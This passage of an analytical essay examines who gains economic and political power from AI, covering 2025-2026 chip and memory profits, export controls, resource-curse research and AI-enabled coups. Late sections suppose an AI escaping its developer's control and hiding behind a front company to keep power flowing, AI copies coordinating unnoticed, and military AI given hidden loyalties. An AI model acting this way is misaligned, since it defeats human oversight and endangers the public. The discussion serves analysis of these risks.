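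He gets the $3 trillion from the roughly $60 trillion that the world spends on labour each year. A company that did a quarter of that work for a fifth of what it costs now would earn $3 trillion. The calculation assumes that competitors don't force the price down further, so it is an illustration rather than a forecast.

Amodei worries that a few people could become rich enough to control government policy while everyone else lost the influence that comes from being needed at work. He supports progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and warns billionaires that if they oppose a good tax, they will eventually get a bad one "designed by a mob". He would benefit enormously from the future he describes, so his support for these taxes is at least not self-serving. He and Anthropic's other founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth.

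Rich owners can gain whichever industry earns the profits. If the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of each industry, whether chip making, AI development or manufacturing, they receive 54 percent of its profits. In reality, a few founders and investors own most of the newest AI companies, so profits would probably spread a little further if they went to older manufacturers. Even then, most would go to a small part of the population.

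The result would be different if competition passed most of the gains on to customers. Imas contrasts electricity, which made its users much richer than its suppliers, with social media, where the platforms kept most of the money. He thinks AI could be more like electricity if free models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones. AI developers then couldn't charge much, but the owners of scarce chips or minerals still could. Lower prices would also be of limited help to people who no longer earn wages.

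Concentration might also stay limited if human work remained valuable, if heirs kept spending their inheritances, or if governments taxed the largest fortunes and could enforce the tax. A government could also give everyone capital directly by taxing spending, buying shares with the money and handing them out. Imas thinks people would be safer owning shares than relying on a monthly payment that the next government might cancel, but the government could easily buy the wrong companies. Trammell suggests that poor countries start buying into the AI supply chain now, before their workers lose their main advantage.

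Suppose a government bought a fifth of every company, buying from each owner in proportion to their holdings, and divided those shares equally among everyone. If ownership were initially distributed as American public stock is, the poorest half would receive about 11 percent of the profits instead of 1 percent, and the richest 1 percent would still receive about 43 percent. If a public fund voted the new shares on people's behalf, people would have more income but no more say in what the companies did, like the pension savers whom Drucker described as owners.

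## Chips, factories and minerals: who can withhold what in 2025 and 2026

The owners of AI companies can divide only what those companies earn, and in the third quarter of 2026 the companies' hardware suppliers earned far more.

### Profits along the supply chain

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run AI models. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures those chips, and firms such as South Korea's SK hynix make the memory that goes beside them. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google put the chips in data centres and rent them out, mostly to other businesses. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use the chips to train models and serve customers.

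NVIDIA and SK hynix (2026) published their own results, and TSMC's appear in ANI's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the figures Anthropic had to disclose before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal saw and Jin described in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

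| Company | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Operating profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (August to October) | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| SK hynix | about $78 billion | about $62 billion | 80% |
| TSMC | $46.7 billion | $27.4 billion | 59% |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –3% |
| OpenAI (press report) | about $10 billion | –$10.9 billion | –109% |

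Quarterly figures like these are normally unaudited. The latest full year of audited accounts for an AI developer is 2025, when Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.1 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026).

Adding the companies' revenues would count some money twice, because Nvidia pays part of what it receives to TSMC and SK hynix. Operating profits avoid this problem because each company has already subtracted what it paid its suppliers. The three hardware companies made a combined operating profit of about $167 billion, while the two developers lost about $11.5 billion. Some of the $167 billion came from outside AI. TSMC, for example, got 21 percent of its revenue from smartphones and 68 percent from high-performance computing, which Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises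 68.7%* describes as a broader category than AI.

Cloud companies seem to earn less per dollar of sales than their chip suppliers. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud business made $11.4 billion on revenue of $33 billion, a margin of 35 percent. Google's cloud margin was about 24 percent. Those figures are a year older than the others and include a lot of ordinary computing.

The profits go to hardware, but hardware isn't quite the same as control of production. Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sells designs and the software that programmers use to run them, and design is cognitive work. If Nvidia belongs on the intelligence side, the comparison is much closer, with profits of about $66 billion for that side after the developers' losses and about $90 billion for the two manufacturers.

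Nvidia also has a lot of practical control over factories it doesn't own. Its commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Unlike EMI, Nvidia has secured its complementary assets by contract, so a rival with an equally good chip might find the capacity already booked.

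Margins are a poor guide to which company could halt the industry. TSMC has the lowest margin of the three hardware companies, but it could probably do the most damage by stopping work. "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories," a market analyst says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). TSMC may be keeping prices low so that customers don't pay to set up a competitor.

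### The memory shortage

SK hynix's results look like those of a company that owns the binding constraint. Its quarterly revenue rose by about 80 trillion won over the year and its operating profit by about 72 trillion, so roughly 90 percent of the extra revenue was profit. Most of the recent growth came from higher prices. In the latest quarter, revenue rose 32 percent and the price of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, rose by a high-twenties percentage, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026).

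AI chips need a stacked type of memory called high-bandwidth memory. SK hynix has almost half the world market for it and says customers want twice as much as it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). The company expects memory shortages to last through 2030, partly because new plants take a long time to build.

Customers have responded by reserving supplies years ahead. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 major customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, and regards its output as effectively sold out through 2029. These agreements limit SK hynix's freedom to withhold memory from the customers who signed them. They also make it much harder for a new company that wants to build AI chips in 2028 to buy memory from SK hynix.

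Owning memory plants does not reliably make a company powerful. SK hynix owned plants in 2023 and still had an operating loss of nearly 8 trillion won, because the world had too much memory. Its position changed because demand grew much faster than anyone could build new capacity. Galbraith's rule about scarcity applies here, but over a few years instead of a century.

The shortage may already be moving profits from Nvidia to memory makers. Tom's Hardware attributes the latest rise in Nvidia's commitments mainly to multiyear memory deals. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent. Higher memory prices could be part of the reason.

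Electricity might be the next shortage. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) cites a Financial Times report, which Reuters could not verify, that Anthropic had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators. Such a deal would suggest that Anthropic doubts the grid can supply enough power in time.

### Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic

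Anthropic's revenue was twelve times as high as a year earlier, and OpenAI's was nearly three times as high. This growth is evidence against the view that intelligence is already a commodity, because people don't usually increase their spending that much, that quickly, on something they can get almost free elsewhere.

Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing also rose, from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. If that ratio kept rising, the developer would keep a growing share of what customers pay.

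In the third quarter, the hardware shortage helped push Anthropic from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the change to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The company said short-term computing cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, without saying how much more. If it cost 50% more, the premium was about $1.7 billion, or three times the quarter's loss. Owners of spare chips could charge Anthropic extra even though it had the customers and the models.

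Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent in the quarter and Nvidia's rose 20 percent. At those rates Anthropic would overtake Nvidia in about two and a half years, but Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144 percent the quarter before, so there is little reason to expect those rates to hold. Nvidia also added more revenue in dollars, $19.6 billion compared with Anthropic's $5.4 billion. Much of Anthropic's revenue goes to the hardware side, since it spent 55 percent of its revenue on computing in the first half of the year.

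Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare because Anthropic counts the whole sale when a cloud company sells Claude, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 of revenue and OpenAI's gives $80. OpenAI estimated its annualised revenue in October at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

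Falling prices are the strongest evidence on the other side. Stanford University's AI Index found that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Kording and Marinescu give a slower rate, with the price halving every six months, but that is still a fall of 29 percent a quarter. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or just over 3 percent. The 29 percent and 3 percent figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that many customers keep buying the newest model instead of paying less for last year's capability.

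How long a developer can charge for the newest model depends on how soon others can copy it. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about a year behind the leading closed models. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated that they were about three months behind on average. If a new model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a free model matches it, the developer makes $7 billion with a twelve-month lead but loses $2 billion with a three-month lead.

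Developers are nevertheless betting heavily that they will have something to sell. By November 10, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Its third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $68 billion. Tully found that about 70 percent of its largest contracts, by value, can't be cancelled. These contracts should get Anthropic cheaper computing than it can rent at short notice, but it still has to pay if demand is lower than expected.

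In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger who called Trammell and Patel's assumptions absurd, reads Anthropic's plan as depending on AI that improves AI. If that works, and better software keeps getting more out of the same chips, the table above could look very different in a few years. For now, the hardware answer is right about profits. Rapid growth shows that people value intelligence highly, but while hardware is scarce, much of what they pay for it goes to the companies that make chips and memory.

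### Buying into the other side

Most of these companies are trying to depend less on their suppliers. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would design its own AI chips with Broadcom. Google has designed its own for about a decade, and Anthropic uses Google's chips as well as Amazon's and Nvidia's. Anthropic has also started to buy chips for data centres that others operate, instead of only renting finished capacity. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data centre's cost, so this is a big change for a company that spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026.

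A developer that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's margin, but it still needs a manufacturer and memory. TSMC could even become stronger if several more companies bid for its production lines.

Hardware companies are moving the other way. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. When Anthropic went public in November, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon and Google each already held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If profits do shift to intelligence, some hardware owners will still share in them.

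Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic bring them income but not much control. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, so other shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust. Amazon and Google probably have more influence through their data centres, which Anthropic needs to serve its customers, than through their shares.

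### What the United States and China withheld

Governments have used the same shortages against each other. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips, until the United States banned that too in October 2023. In December 2024 the United States extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences to export the H20, a weaker chip designed for Chinese customers.

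After that, the United States agreed to allow sales of the H20, and in December 2025 of the much stronger H200, in exchange for a share of the revenue. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips because it wanted them to use domestic ones. Mint reports that Nvidia's forecast in November 2026 still included no revenue from selling AI chips to Chinese data centres.

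This cost Nvidia little. China had supplied about 13 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025, and Nvidia then doubled its sales without China. When a product is scarce, a government can deny it to one buyer and the seller will find another. An embargo would be much more expensive to keep up if nobody else wanted the product.

China adapted partly through better software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, and in December 2024 the model came close to leading American models on many tests. This shows how much good engineering can get out of limited hardware, but it is weaker evidence about whether the embargo works, because the United States initially allowed the sale of those chips. Controls also take years to have their full effect, since existing chips keep running.

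In 2025 Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, offered a system that makes up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it could do nearly twice as many calculations per second as Nvidia's 72-chip system, while using about four times as much power. The extra power use is reasonable in a country that can build power stations quickly, but this approach doesn't help if Huawei can't get enough chips or memory.

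In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. China refined about 90 percent of the world's supply of the rare earths used in magnets and made an even larger share of the magnets. Within two months its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car plant for a week.

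The United States imported only about $170 million worth of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024. A carmaker would pay ten times the price for the few dollars' worth of material in a motor, but that doesn't help if the Chinese government won't issue an export licence.

In October 2025 China announced far wider rules, covering even some goods that other countries make with small amounts of Chinese rare earths. President Trump met President Xi at the end of that month, and China suspended the new rules for a year but kept the April licences. The United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

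China therefore won a visible concession within weeks. American controls may have had a larger effect by slowing Chinese AI, but nobody can see the models that Chinese companies would have trained with more chips. Speed also matters in bargaining. A factory stops when it runs out of magnets, whereas a laboratory without new chips keeps working but progresses more slowly.

The United States responded by paying for an alternative. In July 2025 its Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Without that guarantee, China could cut prices and bankrupt the new supplier, as cheap Chinese supplies had done to earlier ones. Japan started earlier, after China restricted Japan's supplies in 2010. It invested in an Australian producer, among other things, but more than a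 decade later China still supplied about 60 percent of its rare earths, down from about 90 percent.

Refining depends on the kind of tacit skill that Noahpinion describes, so China's controls would be much weaker if AI could learn that skill quickly.

### How long a lead would a country need?

China has a larger industrial base than the United States by almost any measure, but a country that automated production first could grow fast enough to catch up. Suppose output doubles yearly after automation, as Binder calculates, and the other country's output stays the same until it automates too. A lead of T years then multiplies the first country's output by 2^T. If its rival starts with R times as much industry, the lead it needs to draw level is:

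T = log₂ R

Everything then depends on how one measures industry:

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio | Lead the United States needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing value added, about 2024 | 28% | 17% | 1.6 | 0.7 years |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 10,100 TWh | about 4,400 TWh | 2.3 | 1.2 years |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | 34,000 | 8.7 | 3.1 years |
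| Crude steel, 2025 | about 960 million tonnes | about 82 million tonnes | 11.7 | 3.5 years |

A two-year lead would be plenty on the first two measures but far too short on the other two. China also accounted for more than half of the 542,000 robots installed in factories worldwide in 2024.

Value added measures what manufacturers earn from their products after paying for materials. A factory that makes expensive drugs therefore counts for a lot, even though it could do little to help build robots. The figure also converts Chinese prices into dollars at market exchange rates, which makes China's physical output look smaller than it is. Steel tonnage, by contrast, overstates China's industrial strength, because much of its steel has gone into apartment buildings and a tonne of ordinary beams counts as much as a tonne of the best machine parts. A good measure would cover whatever is hardest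 to expand, such as precision gears, machine tools and chips. TSMC's plants in Taiwan would count heavily in that measure, but neither country's steel figures reflect them.

With Japan, South Korea and Germany included, the American side makes about 260 million tonnes of steel a year and needs a lead of only 1.9 years. The required lead is proportional to the doubling time. If production doubled every two years, the United States alone would need a seven-year lead to match China's steel output. If production eventually doubled every week, as Davidson and MacAskill consider possible on Forethought's podcast, it would need a lead of only three and a half weeks. Very fast growth makes the starting base almost irrelevant and being first much more important.

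The same formula supports the argument that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still win industrially. If China got comparable AI a year after the United States, it would still have more than four times as many new robots and nearly six times as much steel. It could then stay ahead by expanding at the same rate, and it might even expand faster because it builds factories more quickly. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in this kind of growth. One possible reason is that they can override local objections and make people wait longer for consumer goods.

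The opposing case starts with the follower's own need for AI. The United States could stretch a one-year lag to three or four years by refusing to share its models and tightening controls on chips. Without enough computing power, a robot is no better than today's robots. The leader's AI might also find production methods that make much of the existing industrial base obsolete, just as typewriter factories were no help in making computers. Binder adds that once production no longer needs workers, a country with few people but enough raw materials could build an enormous industrial base, which would remove one of China's older advantages.

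## Authority and force as a source of economic power, 2025 to 2026

A country that led in both AI and factories would still need people to follow orders. It would need engineers to keep its power stations running, officials to collect its taxes, and soldiers to guard its borders. Some writers conclude that neither intelligence nor production gives anyone power unless other people obey or can be forced to.

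### Does more intelligence bring more power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025) that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which will change society profoundly but slowly. They think people should focus less on how intelligent AI will become and more on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people became powerful by building tools, and that AI is another tool. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than them. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that controlling AI will take up a growing share of human work.

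In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though failing to modernise it has been enormously expensive. A better AI might design a new system, but somebody would still have to approve it, pay for it and retrain the controllers. Fukuyama's example of the unbuilt water pipes illustrates the same problem.

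This definition of power covers more than economic power. A bulldozer greatly increases its driver's ability to modify the environment, but the driver still digs where the landowner wants. AI could likewise let people do far more without changing who gives the orders.

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replies that the most eager users, not the most cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals were slow to adopt specialised prediction software, but he cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. He also expects AI developers to use superintelligent AI to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. If that worked, many of the outside limits would give way, because they depend on the decisions of people, who can change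 their minds.

The doctors are good evidence that AI can spread quickly, but a doctor who consults ChatGPT still writes the prescription and can ignore the advice. Alexander's argument about bureaucracies depends on how well AI can persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money, which makes the prediction look doubtful. But many people are happy to give to charity, and an official who breaks the rules risks much more than a donor does.

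*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects to comparing AI only with people who use it, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the person and AI can never surpass them. In chess, the human partner became useless around 2013 because the program did better alone. A minister might be in the same position, approving whatever the AI recommends because any change would make the plan worse. The minister would still have the legal authority to refuse, but that authority would matter only if he or she could tell when to use it.

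### Stalin, Trevithick and automated firms

In May 2026, Patel made a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026). Patel had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many areas, and the other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel realised that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill at abstract reasoning, the most powerful people are not the most intelligent.

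Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Training an AI to be extremely good at coding doesn't give it that authority, though Patel accepts that an AI could also have a politician's skills and ambition.

A reader objected that someone with an IQ of 70 could hardly become president. Intelligence might be very useful for gaining power even if the person at the top is rarely the most intelligent, much as the Swedish earnings data could hide the benefits of ability. Another answer, from *AI is Not Normal Technology*, is that powerful people don't need to be brilliant physicists because they can hire physicists. An AI with money could hire people too, and to do so it would need a bank account and a believable reason for the work, but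 not much authority.

Patel also distinguishes what intelligence does for a person from what it does for a group. He cites the economist Garett Jones's argument that a person's IQ is only modestly related to income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. The national figures are weaker evidence than they look, because richer countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores. Trevithick's case doesn't depend on those figures, and it fits Teece's account of inventors who lack complementary assets.

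Patel concludes that automated firms outcompeting everyone else in ordinary ways is more likely than a single AI outthinking everyone. A firm run by AI could sell the same product for less, use the profits to expand, and take customers from its rivals. If it started with 1 percent of a market and doubled its share every year, it would have 64 percent after six years. Nobody would have to decide to put it in charge, because each customer would just be choosing a cheaper product.

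Even so, a government could break up or tax such a firm, at least while officials were willing to act and the country could manage without the firm.

### Copies as a workforce

Another reader of Patel's essay pointed out that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share what it learns. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay argued in more detail that people need leaders because their abilities and goals differ. Thousands of nearly identical AI copies, the commenter said, might work towards a common goal without a leader, in ways that people would find hard to prevent or even notice.

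This is a strong reply to the claim that an AI would need to build trust as a politician does, because the AI would not need to win over its own workforce. But copies of the same model can have different aims. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, each instructs its copy to get the better price. Whether the copies would ignore their instructions and cooperate depends on how their developers trained them as well as on how similar they are.

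The copies also can't replace everyone whose help they need. Ten million copies that agree perfectly still need an electrician if the power fails and they have no robot that can fix it. They do reduce the number of people who have to cooperate, which would help a human ruler as much as an AI.

### Would governments still look after people they did not need?

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the most detailed warning about such rulers. Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L, had already argued that AI would entrench existing fortunes. He and Luke Drago add that governments and companies look after ordinary people partly because people earn them money, through taxes or profits, and partly because people can threaten their power, by voting or rebelling. They think AI could remove the financial reason, as oil has in some countries.

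Suppose educating a child for a year costs a government $10,000 and raises the taxes the child will later pay by $15,000 in today's money. The government gains $5,000. If machines do all the work, schooling no longer raises later taxes, and the government loses the $10,000. Drago and Laine expect governments to spend less on schools, health and infrastructure as a result, and more on whatever helps AI companies. People would then have less money to resist with. Governments that rely on AI would also have less reason than oil states to develop other industries, because oil can run out while AI would keep improving.

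The example shows only that the government would lose its financial reason to pay for schools. Rich democracies spend a great deal on retired people, who will never repay it in taxes. They do this because pensioners vote and most other people expect to be old one day. A lot therefore depends on whether voting still works when the government doesn't need the voters' money.

Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. They compare this with Norway, which gets about 30 percent from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia, about 75 percent from oil. But Norway and the Congo get similar shares, and Norwegians live far better than the Congolese and can vote out their government. A rising share of revenue from AI companies would be a reason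 to look more closely, but would not by itself show that a government had stopped caring about its people.

### What oil did to governments

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept control of the oil money.

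Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that rulers mainly want to survive and spend on welfare when they feel threatened. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during an armed rebellion, and providing schools and clinics was one way to stop it from spreading. If this explanation is right, oil money leads rulers to neglect their people only when the rulers also feel safe from them.

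In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. After accounting for income, religion, each country's earlier score and other factors, he found that countries that depended more on oil exports later scored lower. He estimated that depending on oil as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. He found the same pattern outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for farm products.

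Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparing countries with and without oil can miss other differences between them. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so a comparison with Denmark could lead researchers to attribute a much older difference to oil. Using data on 168 countries, going back as far as 1800, they tested whether each country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. They also compared large producers with neighbours that had few resources. They found no sign that resources led to dictatorship, and in some tests resources seemed to help democracy.

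Haber and Menaldo's method deals better with lasting differences between countries, but it treats a barrel of oil in 1930 much like one in 1990. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder moves to democracy after the nationalisations. This makes sense if the danger comes from governments having money they don't need to raise through taxes. It also suggests that AI profits would be more dangerous held by a government than spread among many private owners.

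In a later review of the research, Ross (2015) concluded that oil tends to make dictatorships last longer. That finding lends weaker support to a warning about established democracies, and Norway was already one when it found oil.

But every oil state has needed soldiers, police and officials. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that capable AI and robots would end elites' dependence on the rest of the population, including for military power. He notes that industrial countries built welfare states partly because they feared socialist revolutions. A ruler with a loyal robot army would have less to fear from a rebellion than Sultan Qaboos did, so the experience of oil states may understate the danger.

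### Coups without soldiers

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the legislators out, and that he had not done so. Enough legislators got in to vote against martial law, and it ended after about six hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. An AI developer's executives, or a hacker, could give the systems a hidden loyalty that nobody notices until the army depends on them. A small group could also keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had much weaker systems.

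Suppose a coup needs 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is less than 1 percent. If AI reduces the number needed to ten, the chance rises to 60 percent. In practice, conspirators choose people they trust, and soldiers often do what they think other soldiers will do. This calculation therefore overstates how much a large army protects a country, but it shows why a coup is much easier when it needs fewer people.

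If all the robot soldiers run the same model and that model has a 5 percent chance of refusing an order, there is a 95 percent chance that none of them will refuse, whether there are ten robots or ten million. The same uniformity could protect a country if the model reliably refused illegal orders, because a general could not find even a few robots that would obey. Whoever trains the model therefore has great influence over whether a coup is possible.

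Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several checks:

- Developers and governments should agree on rules against using AI for coups, and military systems should obey the law before any commander.
- Independent experts should test AI systems for hidden loyalties, and developers should protect those systems from tampering, including by their own senior staff.
- Several groups should have access to the most powerful AI, so that a legislature or court isn't helpless against a president who has it.
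- Governments should buy AI from more than one company.

The last check restores some of the independence that is lost when systems run copies of the same model. If three separately built models each have a 50 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will refuse. One refusal might not be enough if the other two models control most of the weapons. Alexander mentions that the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million in 2025 with four developers, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Using several developers is a start only if their systems do different jobs or can block one another.

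All these checks need someone other than the would-be ruler who can enforce them. A president who can dismiss the inspectors can probably also get the tests changed. The checks are therefore most useful if countries adopt them before AI has replaced many soldiers, while soldiers can still stop an order by refusing it.

### Governments and AI companies in 2026

Governments can already restrict who uses an AI model they don't own. In 2026 the United States temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. Such a restriction can be enforced because the company's managers, bank accounts and offices are within reach of American courts. This gives us some reason to doubt that whoever has the best model also decides who may use it. But because the restriction was temporary, it is weak evidence of whether a government could keep a valuable model from foreign customers for years.

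In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop it without breaking the law. That makes it a much weaker check than a law with inspectors who can demand evidence. The choice of a voluntary accord doesn't show that the companies were too powerful to regulate, because Trump may not have wanted to regulate them.

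Companies can restrict governments too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that the Pentagon requested unrestricted use of Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes", which could include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A developer that refuses such a request can prevent abuse, but a private company then decides what an elected government may do.

Carvalho goes further and imagines AI companies cutting off whole countries, much like a national strike. A country whose banks, hospitals and offices depended on one foreign model would find such pressure very hard to resist. The company's home government might stop it, or might want to use the threat itself. Carvalho expects the largest AI companies to become partnerships with the state because of their military importance, which would give the same people control of intelligence, production and force.

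### How long workers could still say no

Any holder of advanced AI, whether a president, a company or the AI itself, depends for now on people who run power plants, mines and factories. These workers can stop production even if they earn little and know nothing about AI. Their power depends partly on how quickly the holder would notice that they had stopped. For someone who mainly needs a data centre to keep running, rough times might be:

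| Who stops work | When the data centre is in trouble |
|---|---|
| Operators of power plants and the grid | Within hours, or a day or two with backup generators |
| Technicians who repair cooling systems and servers | After days or weeks, as equipment fails |
| Miners who supply a coal power plant | After weeks or months, when stockpiles run out |
| Workers in chip factories | After years, though expansion stops much sooner |

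A government can also break a strike. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers who had refused to return to work. The controllers had rare skills and could do expensive damage within hours, but the government had the law on its side and didn't need to replace all of them at once. Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers were enough to keep much of the traffic moving.

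Drago and Laine expect AI rulers to keep paying some manual workers until robots improve. Even under Denain and Rivière's fast assumptions, people still do most physical work in 2030. If robot makers added the equivalent of 30 million workers that year, doubled their output every year and never had to replace a robot, they would pass the equivalent of a billion workers in 2035. If output doubled every two years, they would pass it in 2037. A general strike could therefore remain a serious threat into the middle of the 2030s, and for much longer if robots are less useful than Denain and Rivière assume.

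A small group of workers could lose its veto sooner. American utilities and mines together employ roughly 1.2 million people. If one robot can do the work of three people, 400,000 robots could replace them. Factories making 10 million robots a year would build that many in about two weeks. The workers' veto would then depend mostly on whether robots could handle an unusual fault in an old turbine or a flooded mine, and on parts that other people make, perhaps in another country whose government doesn't want to help.

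Workers' veto over production can weaken long before robots can fully replace them. If robots could run a power grid at only half its usual output, a normal electricity company would still give in to a strike because its customers would be furious, but a dictator who wanted only to keep data centres and army bases supplied might not.

Workers' veto also depends on whether they are refusing a person or a machine. A president can order people back to work, and many will obey because they think the order is legal or fear prison, so a successful refusal depends more on courage and numbers than on information. An AI that had escaped its developer's control would have no such authority, and workers who knew what it was might refuse to help it. But electricity workers don't usually know who they supply. If the AI paid its bills through an ordinary company, they would have no reason to switch it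 off unless somebody found out and told them.

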